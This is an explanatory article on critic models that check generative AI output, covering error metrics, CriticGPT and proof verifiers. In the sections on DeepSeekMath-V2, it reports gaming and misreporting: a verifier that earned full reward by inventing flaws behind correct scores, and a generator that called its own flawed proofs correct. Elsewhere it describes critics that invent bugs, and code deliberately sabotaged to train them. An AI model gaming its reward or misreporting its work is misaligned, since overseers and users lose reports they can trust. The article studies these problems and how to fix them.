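# Separately trained critic models as a check on the output of generative AI

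## What is a separately trained critic, and what is it for?

A separately trained critic is an AI model that reviews the output of another AI model, called the generator. The output may be a report, a proof, a program or an answer to a question, and the critic judges it before anyone relies on it. "Separately trained" means that the critic has had its own training in reviewing, even if its developers built it from the same base model as the generator. The appeal is much the same as that of having a referee check an author's work. An author who misses a mistake while writing may well miss it again while rereading, but a second reader might catch it.

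Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, and the generator drafts four sentences: "Hodgkin was born in Cairo in 1910. She read chemistry at Somerville College, Oxford. She used X-ray crystallography to work out the structures of penicillin and vitamin B12. She received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1969." The last sentence is wrong, because she received the prize in 1964. Her group solved the structure of insulin in 1969, which makes the error easy to believe.

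The draft now goes to the critic. *RLAC* (2025), a method for training a generator against an adversarial critic, uses four-sentence biographies like this one. It instructs the critic to pick the sentence with the most clearly verifiable factual error and explain briefly what is wrong. A good critic would pick sentence four and give 1964 as the right year. The generator receives the comment and changes only the date, and the user sees only the corrected version.

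The process can also fail at each step. A critic that passes the draft lets the wrong date through, and a critic that objects to Cairo may lead the generator to replace a true statement with a false one. Even when an objection is justified, the revision may still be wrong. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) gives examples of a successful and a failed revision from US tax returns. In the first, the generator entered a taxable income of 146,000 although its own working gave 147,097; the verifier flagged the line and the revision corrected it. In the second, the generator drafted an incorrect tax liability of 12,222.30 and revised it to 11,080.34, which was also incorrect. A third component, which chooses between the draft and the revision, kept the draft.

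Reviewers differ in how separate they are from the generator. The least separate is a fresh session of the generator, which reads the draft without the context of the session that wrote it. A critic with its own training on a shared base model is more separate. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced one such critic, CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model for reviewing answers from ChatGPT, which was also based on GPT-4. The reviewer can also be another model from the same family (models from one developer that share a design and much of their training) or a model from a different company. For example, Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a setup in which GPT writes a research report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Claude is a general-purpose model, so its separation comes from having a different developer rather than from training as a critic. Evidence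 about one degree of separation does not automatically apply to another.

### What a critic returns

A critic can return a score for quality, a verdict of pass or fail, or a critique, meaning written comments that identify faults and often explain how to fix them. An early survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), defined a critic model broadly enough to cover all three, as anything that reads a request and a complete or partial output and produces numerical or written feedback.

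A threshold turns a critic's score into a decision to accept or reject a draft. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of several models that drafts scholarly documents. Its critic scores each draft from 0 to 100 on how likely a reputable journal would be to accept it. If the score is below a set mark, typically 85, the draft goes back to the writing model with the critic's comments. The designers withhold the source materials so that the critic judges the draft as written, for clarity and coherence, and they accept that it therefore cannot compare claims with their sources. Such a critic could catch an error in the date of Hodgkin's prize only if it already knew the date.

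Models asked to grade on a fine scale do not always use the middle of it. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) asked two reasoning models to judge programs on a scale from 1 to 5, or as correct, partially correct or incorrect, but the models mostly chose the extremes, so the paper settled for right or wrong. Other teams keep a coarse scale and tie each level to a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs that first lists the issues it finds and then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. *CriticGen* (2026) trains one model to produce, for each item of a rubric, a score, a reason, a suggested revision and a rewritten answer, in that order.

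A critic can score a proof correctly and still be wrong about its flaws. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward in training by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real. The quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change.

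### Four uses

The simplest use of a critic is as a gate, which lets through the outputs the critic passes and holds back the rest. Some recent mathematical systems use a gate on parts of an argument. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes one called Danus, in which parallel workers share a store of established facts and an independent language-model verifier reviews each entry. A false lemma that gets past this verifier does more harm than a false final answer, because other workers may build on it.

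A critic can also choose the best of several drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) separates the chance that a correct candidate exists from the chance that the system picks it, and the second is often what limits performance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated attempts by the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a right answer for 98% of problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. A good critic is one way to close such a gap. It can misjudge some candidates, as long as the ones it scores highest are correct.

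When the critic guides a revision, the critique matters more than the score. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three stages as initial response, feedback and refinement. Designers disagree about whether the critic should also do the refining. In *Artificial Organisations*, the critic is not allowed to rewrite anything. In Microsoft's product, the reviewing model produces the improved report, though *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) says the aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author".

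The last use is in training the generator, before it reaches any user. A critic's scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. A model that supplies such scores is called a reward model. Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator this way, using the verifier's scores. A reward model that favours a type of bad proof trains the generator to write more proofs of that type, whereas a gate that wrongly passes a bad proof lets through only that one.

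### "Self-critique" and "critic"

The terms "self-critique", "self-correction" and "self-verification" regularly cause confusion because they can mean either that one model rereads its own text or that a system checks itself with a second model inside it. *Double-Checker* (2025) is an example of the first, since it trained a single model to analyse its own answer, suggest improvements and judge the answer correct or incorrect. Kamoi and colleagues list under self-correction several systems of the second kind, in which GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 writes and a much smaller, separately trained T5 model supplies the feedback. They call the first kind same-model correction and the second cross-model correction, though to a user both look like a machine checking its own work.

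DeepSeekMath-V2 uses both a separate critic and self-checking. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the dedicated verifier easily found flaws. The generator's training had started from the verifier's weights. They then used the verifier to reward honest self-assessment, and in the final system one model both writes and reviews the proofs. "Self-verifiable" in the paper's title therefore describes a model that learned to check itself from a separate critic.

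"Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how well things will turn out from the current position. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for language models. The critic is a value function that takes a request and the part of the answer written so far, and forecasts the reward the finished answer will earn. Training compares the forecast with the actual reward to work out which steps deserve credit. A reward model usually scores a completed answer and stays fixed while the generator learns, but the value function has to keep learning because the generator whose rewards it forecasts keeps changing.

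A value function of this kind doesn't write comments or find faults. The most confusing term is "critic-free", which describes training methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) that drop the value function and compare each answer with others to the same request. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, so their training was "critic-free" even though a critic in the reviewer sense supplied the rewards. *Critique-RL* (2025) adds to the confusion by calling its generator an actor and its comment-writing model a critic. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) combines the two ideas in a critic that predicts the likely outcome of an agent's action and then writes its evaluation in words. From here on, "critic" means the reviewer.

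### Two errors and how to count them

A critic's over-acceptance rate is the share of faulty outputs that it passes, and its over-rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that it fails. For example, a generator might write 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. If the critic passes 120 of the wrong answers and fails 35 of the right ones, its over-acceptance rate is 40% (120 of 300) and its over-rejection rate is 5% (35 of 700).

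Someone who uses the approved answers cares about a different ratio, the share of those answers that are right. Of the 785 answers that passed, 665 are right, so this accepted accuracy is 84.7%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compares many pairings of generator and verifier, subtracts the generator's own accuracy from this figure and calls the difference verifier gain. Here it is 14.7 percentage points.

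Written comments need their own measures. The catch rate is the share of real faults that the critic flags, and flag precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults. If each wrong answer above contains one fault, and each answer the critic fails gets one flag, either correctly placed or a false alarm, the catch rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%, and flag precision is 180 out of 215, or 84%. In longer texts, a critic may correctly fail a report but flag an imaginary fault and miss the real one, so its catch rate for that report is zero even though its verdict is right. Testers often measure the catch rate with planted errors, so that they know what there is to find.

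The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to misread, because a "positive" may be an approval or an alarm. Lu and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it the same way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, so their false-positive rates are over-acceptance rates and their false-negative rates are over-rejection rates. One language-model verifier had an over-acceptance rate of 33.6% and an over-rejection rate of 16.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, instead over-rejected more than it over-accepted, with rates of 39.2% and 2.0%, on tests whose wrong answers the experimenters had created artificially by corrupting material.

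*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI tools for economic theory, uses these terms the opposite way. It calls a spurious objection a false positive and a fault that the verifier misses a false negative, and it considers false negatives more dangerous. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) likewise uses "false positive" for a correct database query that a model flags as defective. Its false positive rates therefore measure over-rejection, and they were 47% for Deepseek-r1:70b, 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7% for o1-preview and zero for two other models. These were general models from 2025 or earlier, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

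*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a third convention, dividing the false flags by all the flags a reviewer raised. This gives one minus flag precision (with doubtful flags counted as real). The rate can rise even when the critic raises fewer false flags. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 9 false flags on a set of machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its total fell from 131 flags to 69, so the "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%. These numbers can't be converted to over-rejection because they are counts of flags, not papers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses two further terms, "completeness" and "soundness", for one minus over-rejection and one minus over-acceptance, respectively.

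### The arithmetic of a gate

Many systems do more than hold back a rejected draft: they ask the generator for another and repeat until the critic accepts one. If every attempt has the same chance of being right, independently of earlier attempts, the answer that finally emerges is right with a probability equal to the accepted accuracy. Write p for the generator's accuracy, c for the share of right answers that the critic passes and f for its over-acceptance rate. Then

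accepted accuracy = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

For the critic above, this is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.120), or 84.7%. In the table, p stays at 70% and c at 95%, and only the over-acceptance rate changes.

| Over-acceptance rate | Drafts approved | Accepted accuracy | Verifier gain | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.5% | 95.7% | 25.7 points | 1.44 |
| 40% | 78.5% | 84.7% | 14.7 points | 1.27 |
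| 80% | 90.5% | 73.5% | 3.5 points | 1.10 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 70.0% | none | 1.05 |

In the last row, the critic passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its approval carries no information. Approval from the critic in the row above is only slightly more informative. That critic rejects nearly one draft in ten, so it appears to be filtering, but it passes 80% of wrong answers and improves the result by only 3.5 points.

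*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) restates the same formula in terms of odds, which are easier to reason with. The odds of a right answer after acceptance equal the odds before, multiplied by c/f. A generator that is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The critic with 40% over-acceptance multiplies them by 2.375, which gives 5.54, or 84.7% again. Verifier gain therefore depends on both the generator and the critic. The same critic would raise a generator that is right 30% of the time to 50.4%, but one that is right 95% of the time only to 97.8%.

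The two errors also differ in their effects, since over-rejection mostly adds drafts, whereas over-acceptance puts wrong answers in front of the user. The formula shows the difference when it is applied to the rates that Gupta and Joshi report, again with a generator that is 70% accurate. The lenient verifier gives an accepted accuracy of 85.3% after an average of 1.5 drafts, and the strict AceMath model gives 98.6% after 2.3. The comparison probably makes the strict model look better than it is, because artificially corrupted answers may be easier to reject than a generator's own plausible mistakes.

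Limiting the number of attempts changes the results slightly. Iyengar gives an exact formula for N tries, which counts it as a failure if the system accepts no answer and abstains. With 40% over-acceptance, the system gives a right answer 66.5% of the time with one try, 80.8% with two and 83.9% with three. With more tries, the rate approaches a limit of 84.7%. The one-try rate is below the generator's unaided 70% because the gate rejects some right answers and the system can't try again.

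The weak point is the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, and if all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the set. Adding critics may not help either, because critics tend to miss the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

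An extreme case shows how much this matters for a gate. Suppose the generator's 70% accuracy comes from seven questions in ten that it always answers correctly and three that it always gets wrong. Resampling can never produce a right answer to those three, but it gives the critic more chances to approve a wrong one. With 40% over-acceptance, 40% of these questions end in an approved wrong answer after one try, 64% after two and 99% after ten. By then nearly every question has an approved answer, and about 70% of the approved answers are right, the same as with no critic.

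## How is a critic trained from faults that people have marked?

The most direct way to train a critic is to collect people's comments on faulty outputs and teach a model to write similar comments. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI with summaries. Their labellers, people hired to write and rate training examples, wrote questions about short stories, news and Wikipedia articles, and a model answered each in a paragraph or less. Labellers then wrote critiques of the answers, and the researchers trained models to imitate those critiques. In one example, a model was asked about a story's setting and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is actually set in a video game, since the narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve".

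The generator and the critic were the same model here. It learned from one mixed set of examples to write summaries, critique them and do several related tasks, such as judging whether a critique was valid. The researchers wanted the critic to have all the generator's knowledge. Their results therefore concern the least separate kind of critic, although this one was trained to review.

In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could find. Some saw eight critiques from the model, and they found about 50% more faults than the others while taking only slightly longer. Without critiques, labellers found at least one fault in 54% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 78% when they had critiques.

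People might accept whatever a machine suggests, which would produce the same rise. To rule this out, the researchers asked some labellers to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they hid in each. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so they still missed more than half of the flaws even with help. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged all the other critiques of their work. They considered 71% of the aided critiques and 73% of the unaided ones valid, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

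Labellers rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as more helpful, even though larger models also wrote summaries that were harder to find fault with. This trend with model size was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat it as a general law. People still wrote considerably more helpful critiques than the best model did.

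The models were better at telling that a summary was faulty than at explaining why. To compare the two skills, the researchers chose the better summary from each pair in two ways: by the model's estimate of the probability that each contained a flaw, and by how severe people judged the flaws named in the model's critiques to be. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. The models may detect real faults that they can't put into words. But a model might also recognise a particular labeller's writing style and guess from that how many faults the text contains, in which case there is no hidden fault to explain.

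A model trained to copy labellers' critiques is also unlikely to write one that no labeller would have written. This limit matters a great deal for work that people find hard to check, though little for summaries that a person can check in ten minutes.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

CriticGPT, OpenAI's reviewer of ChatGPT's code, learned from rankings instead. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. In this method, a reward model learns to score outputs from people's rankings of them. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), so they differed only in their later training.

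In the first step of that training, a contractor received a question and ChatGPT's answer, at least half of which was Python code, and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug in a comment, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. In one case, the user wanted a function that makes a given number of empty lists, and ChatGPT's version correctly made each list separately. The contractor replaced it with a shorter expression that makes one list and refers to it many times, so changing any of the lists changes them all. The edited code still runs and looks tidier than the original.

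The contractor then checked that the bug was hard enough by running an existing critic on the code three times. The critic had to miss the bug at least once; otherwise, the contractor was supposed to insert a subtler one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT.

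The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, then optimised the critic against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

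Planting a bug in working code makes critiques of the code easier to rank, because the contractor ranking them knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. With unmodified code, the contractor must first find out what is wrong, if anything. Critiques often make obscure claims that the contractor can't easily verify, and the contractor may not notice a serious bug that every critique has missed, so style sways the ranking. Many answers also have no serious fault, and comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding one.

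The measurements support this reasoning. Contractors agreed much more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without the sabotaged code did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. GPT-4 graded that comparison, and the paper gives no human ratings for it.

### Catching more and inventing more

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that the models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. In one of their published examples, CriticGPT did both in a single review. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT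 correctly pointed out that an attacker could get round the check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2". It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had never asked for anything else.

The researchers built a search procedure to control this trade, called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques quote passages from the answer and attach a comment to each. The procedure makes the critic start a new quotation, whether or not it would have stopped there, and samples four ways of continuing. The reward model scores the four, and the two best go forward. Each of these receives another forced quotation and four new continuations, and the cycle repeats until there have been four rounds. The first round yields 4 critiques and each later round 8, which makes 28 in all. The procedure then returns the critique with the highest value of

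reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

As an invented example, suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and highlights two passages, while another scores 1.4 and highlights four. With a length modifier of 0.2 per highlight, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.4, they are 2.8 and 3.0, so the longer one does. Someone who wants to catch more bugs and can tolerate more false alarms can raise the modifier without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middle setting, which gave four highlighted passages on average.

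Nobody knows which setting is best for helping people rate answers for ChatGPT's training, which was OpenAI's goal. To find out, the researchers would have had to collect separate ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

### What CriticGPT caught

To evaluate the critic, contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to a human contractor's in 62.8%. The paper's range for the first figure, 59.6% to 65.8%, is a 69% confidence interval, and the more usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT's critiques containing fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

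The margin was wider on planted bugs, where contractors preferred CriticGPT to people more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also missed fewer of those bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few. The human reviewers were representative of OpenAI's contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python and around fifty minutes spent on each review, but they were not the best reviewers available. They tended to write fewer comments and often lacked knowledge of the software library involved.

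People had already noticed every "natural" bug in these comparisons, so these bugs are easier to find than the ones a critic is most needed for. Another experiment used CriticGPT to look for faults that people had missed, in a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reexamined the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rerated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time.

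The two percentages describe different sets of answers, because the 24% covers only those that CriticGPT had flagged. The comparison is still useful because picking out suspicious answers is part of a critic's job, but some of the difference may come from contractors who found a critique persuasive. The other 76% of flagged answers had no confirmed problem of that size.

Contractors working with CriticGPT produced reviews with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's alone, though more than those of unaided people. These reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Each contractor began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors kept many comments and deleted many others but seldom added their own, so they improved the reviews mainly by removing bad comments.

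In one experiment, contractors saw a correct and an incorrect program for a hard competition problem and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but had given the critic only one attempt at each program.

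The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation assumes catching more bugs leads to better ratings and eventually a better ChatGPT. They did not test this by training a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. Critics could remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent biases of their own. Invented bugs remained common in absolute terms. The code was also short, and a reviewer could usually point to the fault in one place, whereas real bugs can spread over many lines or files.

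A more recent benchmark partly covers this last gap. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests review agents on 1,800 review tasks from real software projects, using bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent on the open-source projects ran on Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated critic. Its top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that people found before the change was merged into the main code, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Counting only five comments stops an agent from raising its catch rate by flagging everything. The agents did worse on large and mixed changes, the kind that CriticGPT's tests left out.

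### Do planted errors teach a critic to find natural ones?

The planted bugs used to train CriticGPT were more severe and harder to spot than the natural bugs people had found in ChatGPT's code, and they were of different kinds. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT's reviews of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, partly because CriticGPT had learned to skip many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

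Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much sharper drop. They trained small models on worked examples of multiplication and Sudoku. In a fifth of the examples, a program had inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. One model then recognised 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the errors made by an ordinarily trained version of the same model. For another model, on multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%. The inserted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors digit for digit if it had enough tries. The models had apparently learned to recognise errors where the program tended to put them, rather than where models tend to make them.

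These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they were correcting their own work in the middle of a calculation. CriticGPT, by contrast, is a separate critic trained by reinforcement learning on bugs that people had devised, and it did improve on natural bugs. Still, the result shows that a high catch rate on planted errors can be a very poor predictor of the catch rate on natural ones, even when the two kinds look alike.

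It may also matter who inserts the errors. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model insert errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems and then critique them, with limited success. They then used mistakes that seven other models had made naturally. The model writing the training critiques could see a correct solution to the same problem, which made it less likely to approve a wrong one. The researchers kept only critiques that led to a valid correction, an idea discussed in the next section. The finished critic had to work without the correct solution. On deliberately incorrect solutions, it produced a right answer 50.0% of the time, up from 39.7% before training. On solutions by its own base model, the rate rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, though many of those solutions were already right, which left less to correct.

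McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs, in the hope that these would resemble a model's own mistakes more closely than bugs planted by contractors do. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar system, in which one agent earns a reward for inserting valid and suitably difficult bugs and another tries to repair them. Failed repairs become new bugs, which adds mistakes that nobody designed. However, the system trains a repairer rather than a critic, and a critic trained this way would still need to be tested on natural faults.

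### Checking the critic's own comments

CriticGPT's contractors marked invented bugs by hand in every comparison. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system from the previous section, another model does part of that work. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof, had a DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier started from a model of the same DeepSeek generation as the one that wrote the proofs, so its training made it separate, as with CriticGPT.

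The experts' marks were scores for whole proofs and not comments on particular steps. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore earned 0.5. Nothing in this reward depends on the faults that the verifier lists, which is why it could earn full marks with invented ones.

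To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded a set of the verifier's written analyses, and a second verifier learned to predict those grades. An analysis got 0 if none of the faults it reported were real and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if they were all real, the wording was accurate and the score fit the faults. The first verifier's new reward was its old reward multiplied by this grade, so a correct score supported only by invented faults now earned 0 instead of 1.

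The resulting rise in analysis quality, from 0.85 to 0.96, calls for some caution. The second verifier produced both scores, and it also produced the reward that the first verifier was trained to maximise. Some rise was therefore to be expected even if the analyses had only become better at scoring well with the second verifier. Grades from mathematicians on the new analyses would have been stronger evidence.

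The second verifier also checks only the faults that an analysis reports. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so it can improve flag precision but does not directly improve the catch rate. For a proof that deserves 0.5, a verifier earns 0 if it gives the right score for an invented reason, but 0.5 if it approves the proof outright and reports no faults. Only the comparison with the expert's score discourages missing a fault.

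Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, used a stricter check to train a verifier for university-level proofs. Their experts marked every error in a proof and separated fatal errors from repairable ones, because the first error is often harmless while a later one ruins the proof. A second model then compared the verifier's analysis with the expert's, and both missed and invented faults reduced the verifier's reward. The verifier was trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, and reviewed proofs from various other models. The table shows its errors on 94 proofs that it had not seen in training, as the researchers added measures one at a time.

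| Stage | Over-acceptance rate | Over-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a verifier | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the right reasons as well | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly faulty | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| About 1,200 repaired, sound proofs added | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Acceptance only if eight separate reviews all approve | 15.0% | 20.6% |

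Rewarding the reasons lowered over-acceptance by 4.8 points, whereas Shao and colleagues saw no change in the accuracy of their scores. The penalty for missed faults may explain the difference, but the test had only 94 proofs, so 4.8 points is four or five proofs at most. The balance of the training examples had a much larger effect. Training mostly on faulty proofs made the verifier reject 43.2% of sound ones, and adding repaired proofs lowered this to 18.6%. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on code with a planted bug, which may be one reason it so often reported bugs that weren't there.

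Kong and colleagues also measured how often general-purpose models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, testing eleven model configurations on 888 proofs. The share of invalid proofs that a model rejected fell by 12.3 points on average once the model also had to identify the actual errors. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A user who only needs to filter out invalid proofs may not mind, but a generator that revises its proof in response to a critique that identifies the wrong error will try to fix the wrong step.

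### Training the generator with both verifiers

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it in the verifier's format. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the assessment. That mark is high only if the generator's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. A worthless proof gets 0 if the generator rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the generator assesses it accurately. A perfect proof rated as perfect gets 1. The generator is therefore rewarded for reporting its errors, but it does best to find and correct them before it answers.

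*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a general-purpose model trained with these techniques reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result can't show how much the verifiers contributed, since the model's training differed in other ways too.

As the generator improves, its mistakes get subtler, and the verifier needs new marked examples to keep up. Experts take longer and longer to mark them, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking as well. The verifier reviews each new proof many times. When a review reports faults, the checking step runs several times, and a majority of those runs decides whether the faults are real. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no review produces a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. All other proofs are either sent to a human expert or discarded. In the last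 two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

The procedure relies on at least some of the reviews catching a real error. If the verifier misses an error every time, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect, and the next verifier learns to approve the error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

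## How is a critic trained from the revisions it leads to?

A critic can also learn from the revisions its critiques lead to, without people marking faults or ranking critiques. It writes a critique, the generator revises its draft in response, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is good. Tang and colleagues used this idea as a filter, keeping only the training critiques that led to a valid correction. With reinforcement learning, the critic writes critiques during training and learns from its bad ones as well as its good ones.

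Each round of practice starts from one draft. The critic writes several critiques of it, and the generator, which stays fixed, revises the draft once in response to each. Since the draft and the generator are the same every time, the revisions differ only because of the critiques or by chance. GRPO, the training method that compares each output with others for the same request, then gives every critique an "advantage":

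A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is the score of the revision that followed critique i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a short story, and the revisions score 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first critique more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before. If all four revisions had scored 5, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing. The critic therefore learns little from drafts that are hopeless or already perfect.

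The formula compares critiques only with each other. If the original story deserved a 7, three of the four critiques made it worse, yet the formula does not penalize the second critique. If every critique in a group made the story worse, training would still reinforce the least harmful one.

### Code, where tests decide

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a critic this way for programming problems. They call the method CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The generator and critic both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, so they differ only in the critic's extra training. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the problem's tests and 0 otherwise.

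At the start, very few critiques lead to a successful revision, so the critic first learns by imitation. A computer tests the draft program, and the results determine which hint Qwen2.5-Coder gets when it writes a critique. If the program fails some tests, the hint contains the error message and the failed test. If it fails them all, the hint suggests starting again. The critic then learns to write the same critique without the hint, and reinforcement learning follows. The finished critic has to judge a program by reading it, because it can't run any tests.

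The table shows one round of review on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The middle columns are percentages of all programs, so the pass rate is the original 7.88% plus the percentage fixed minus the percentage broken.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained (self-critique) | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
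| GPT-4o, untrained as a critic | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL after imitation only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The trained critic fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o, a stronger model from another developer, but broke fewer than half as many as GPT-4o did. Its pass rate matched the 11.76% that untrained Qwen2.5-Coder reached when given the test results while writing its critique. Although the critic was trained only on single rounds, further rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24% after five, compared with 9.21% for self-critique.

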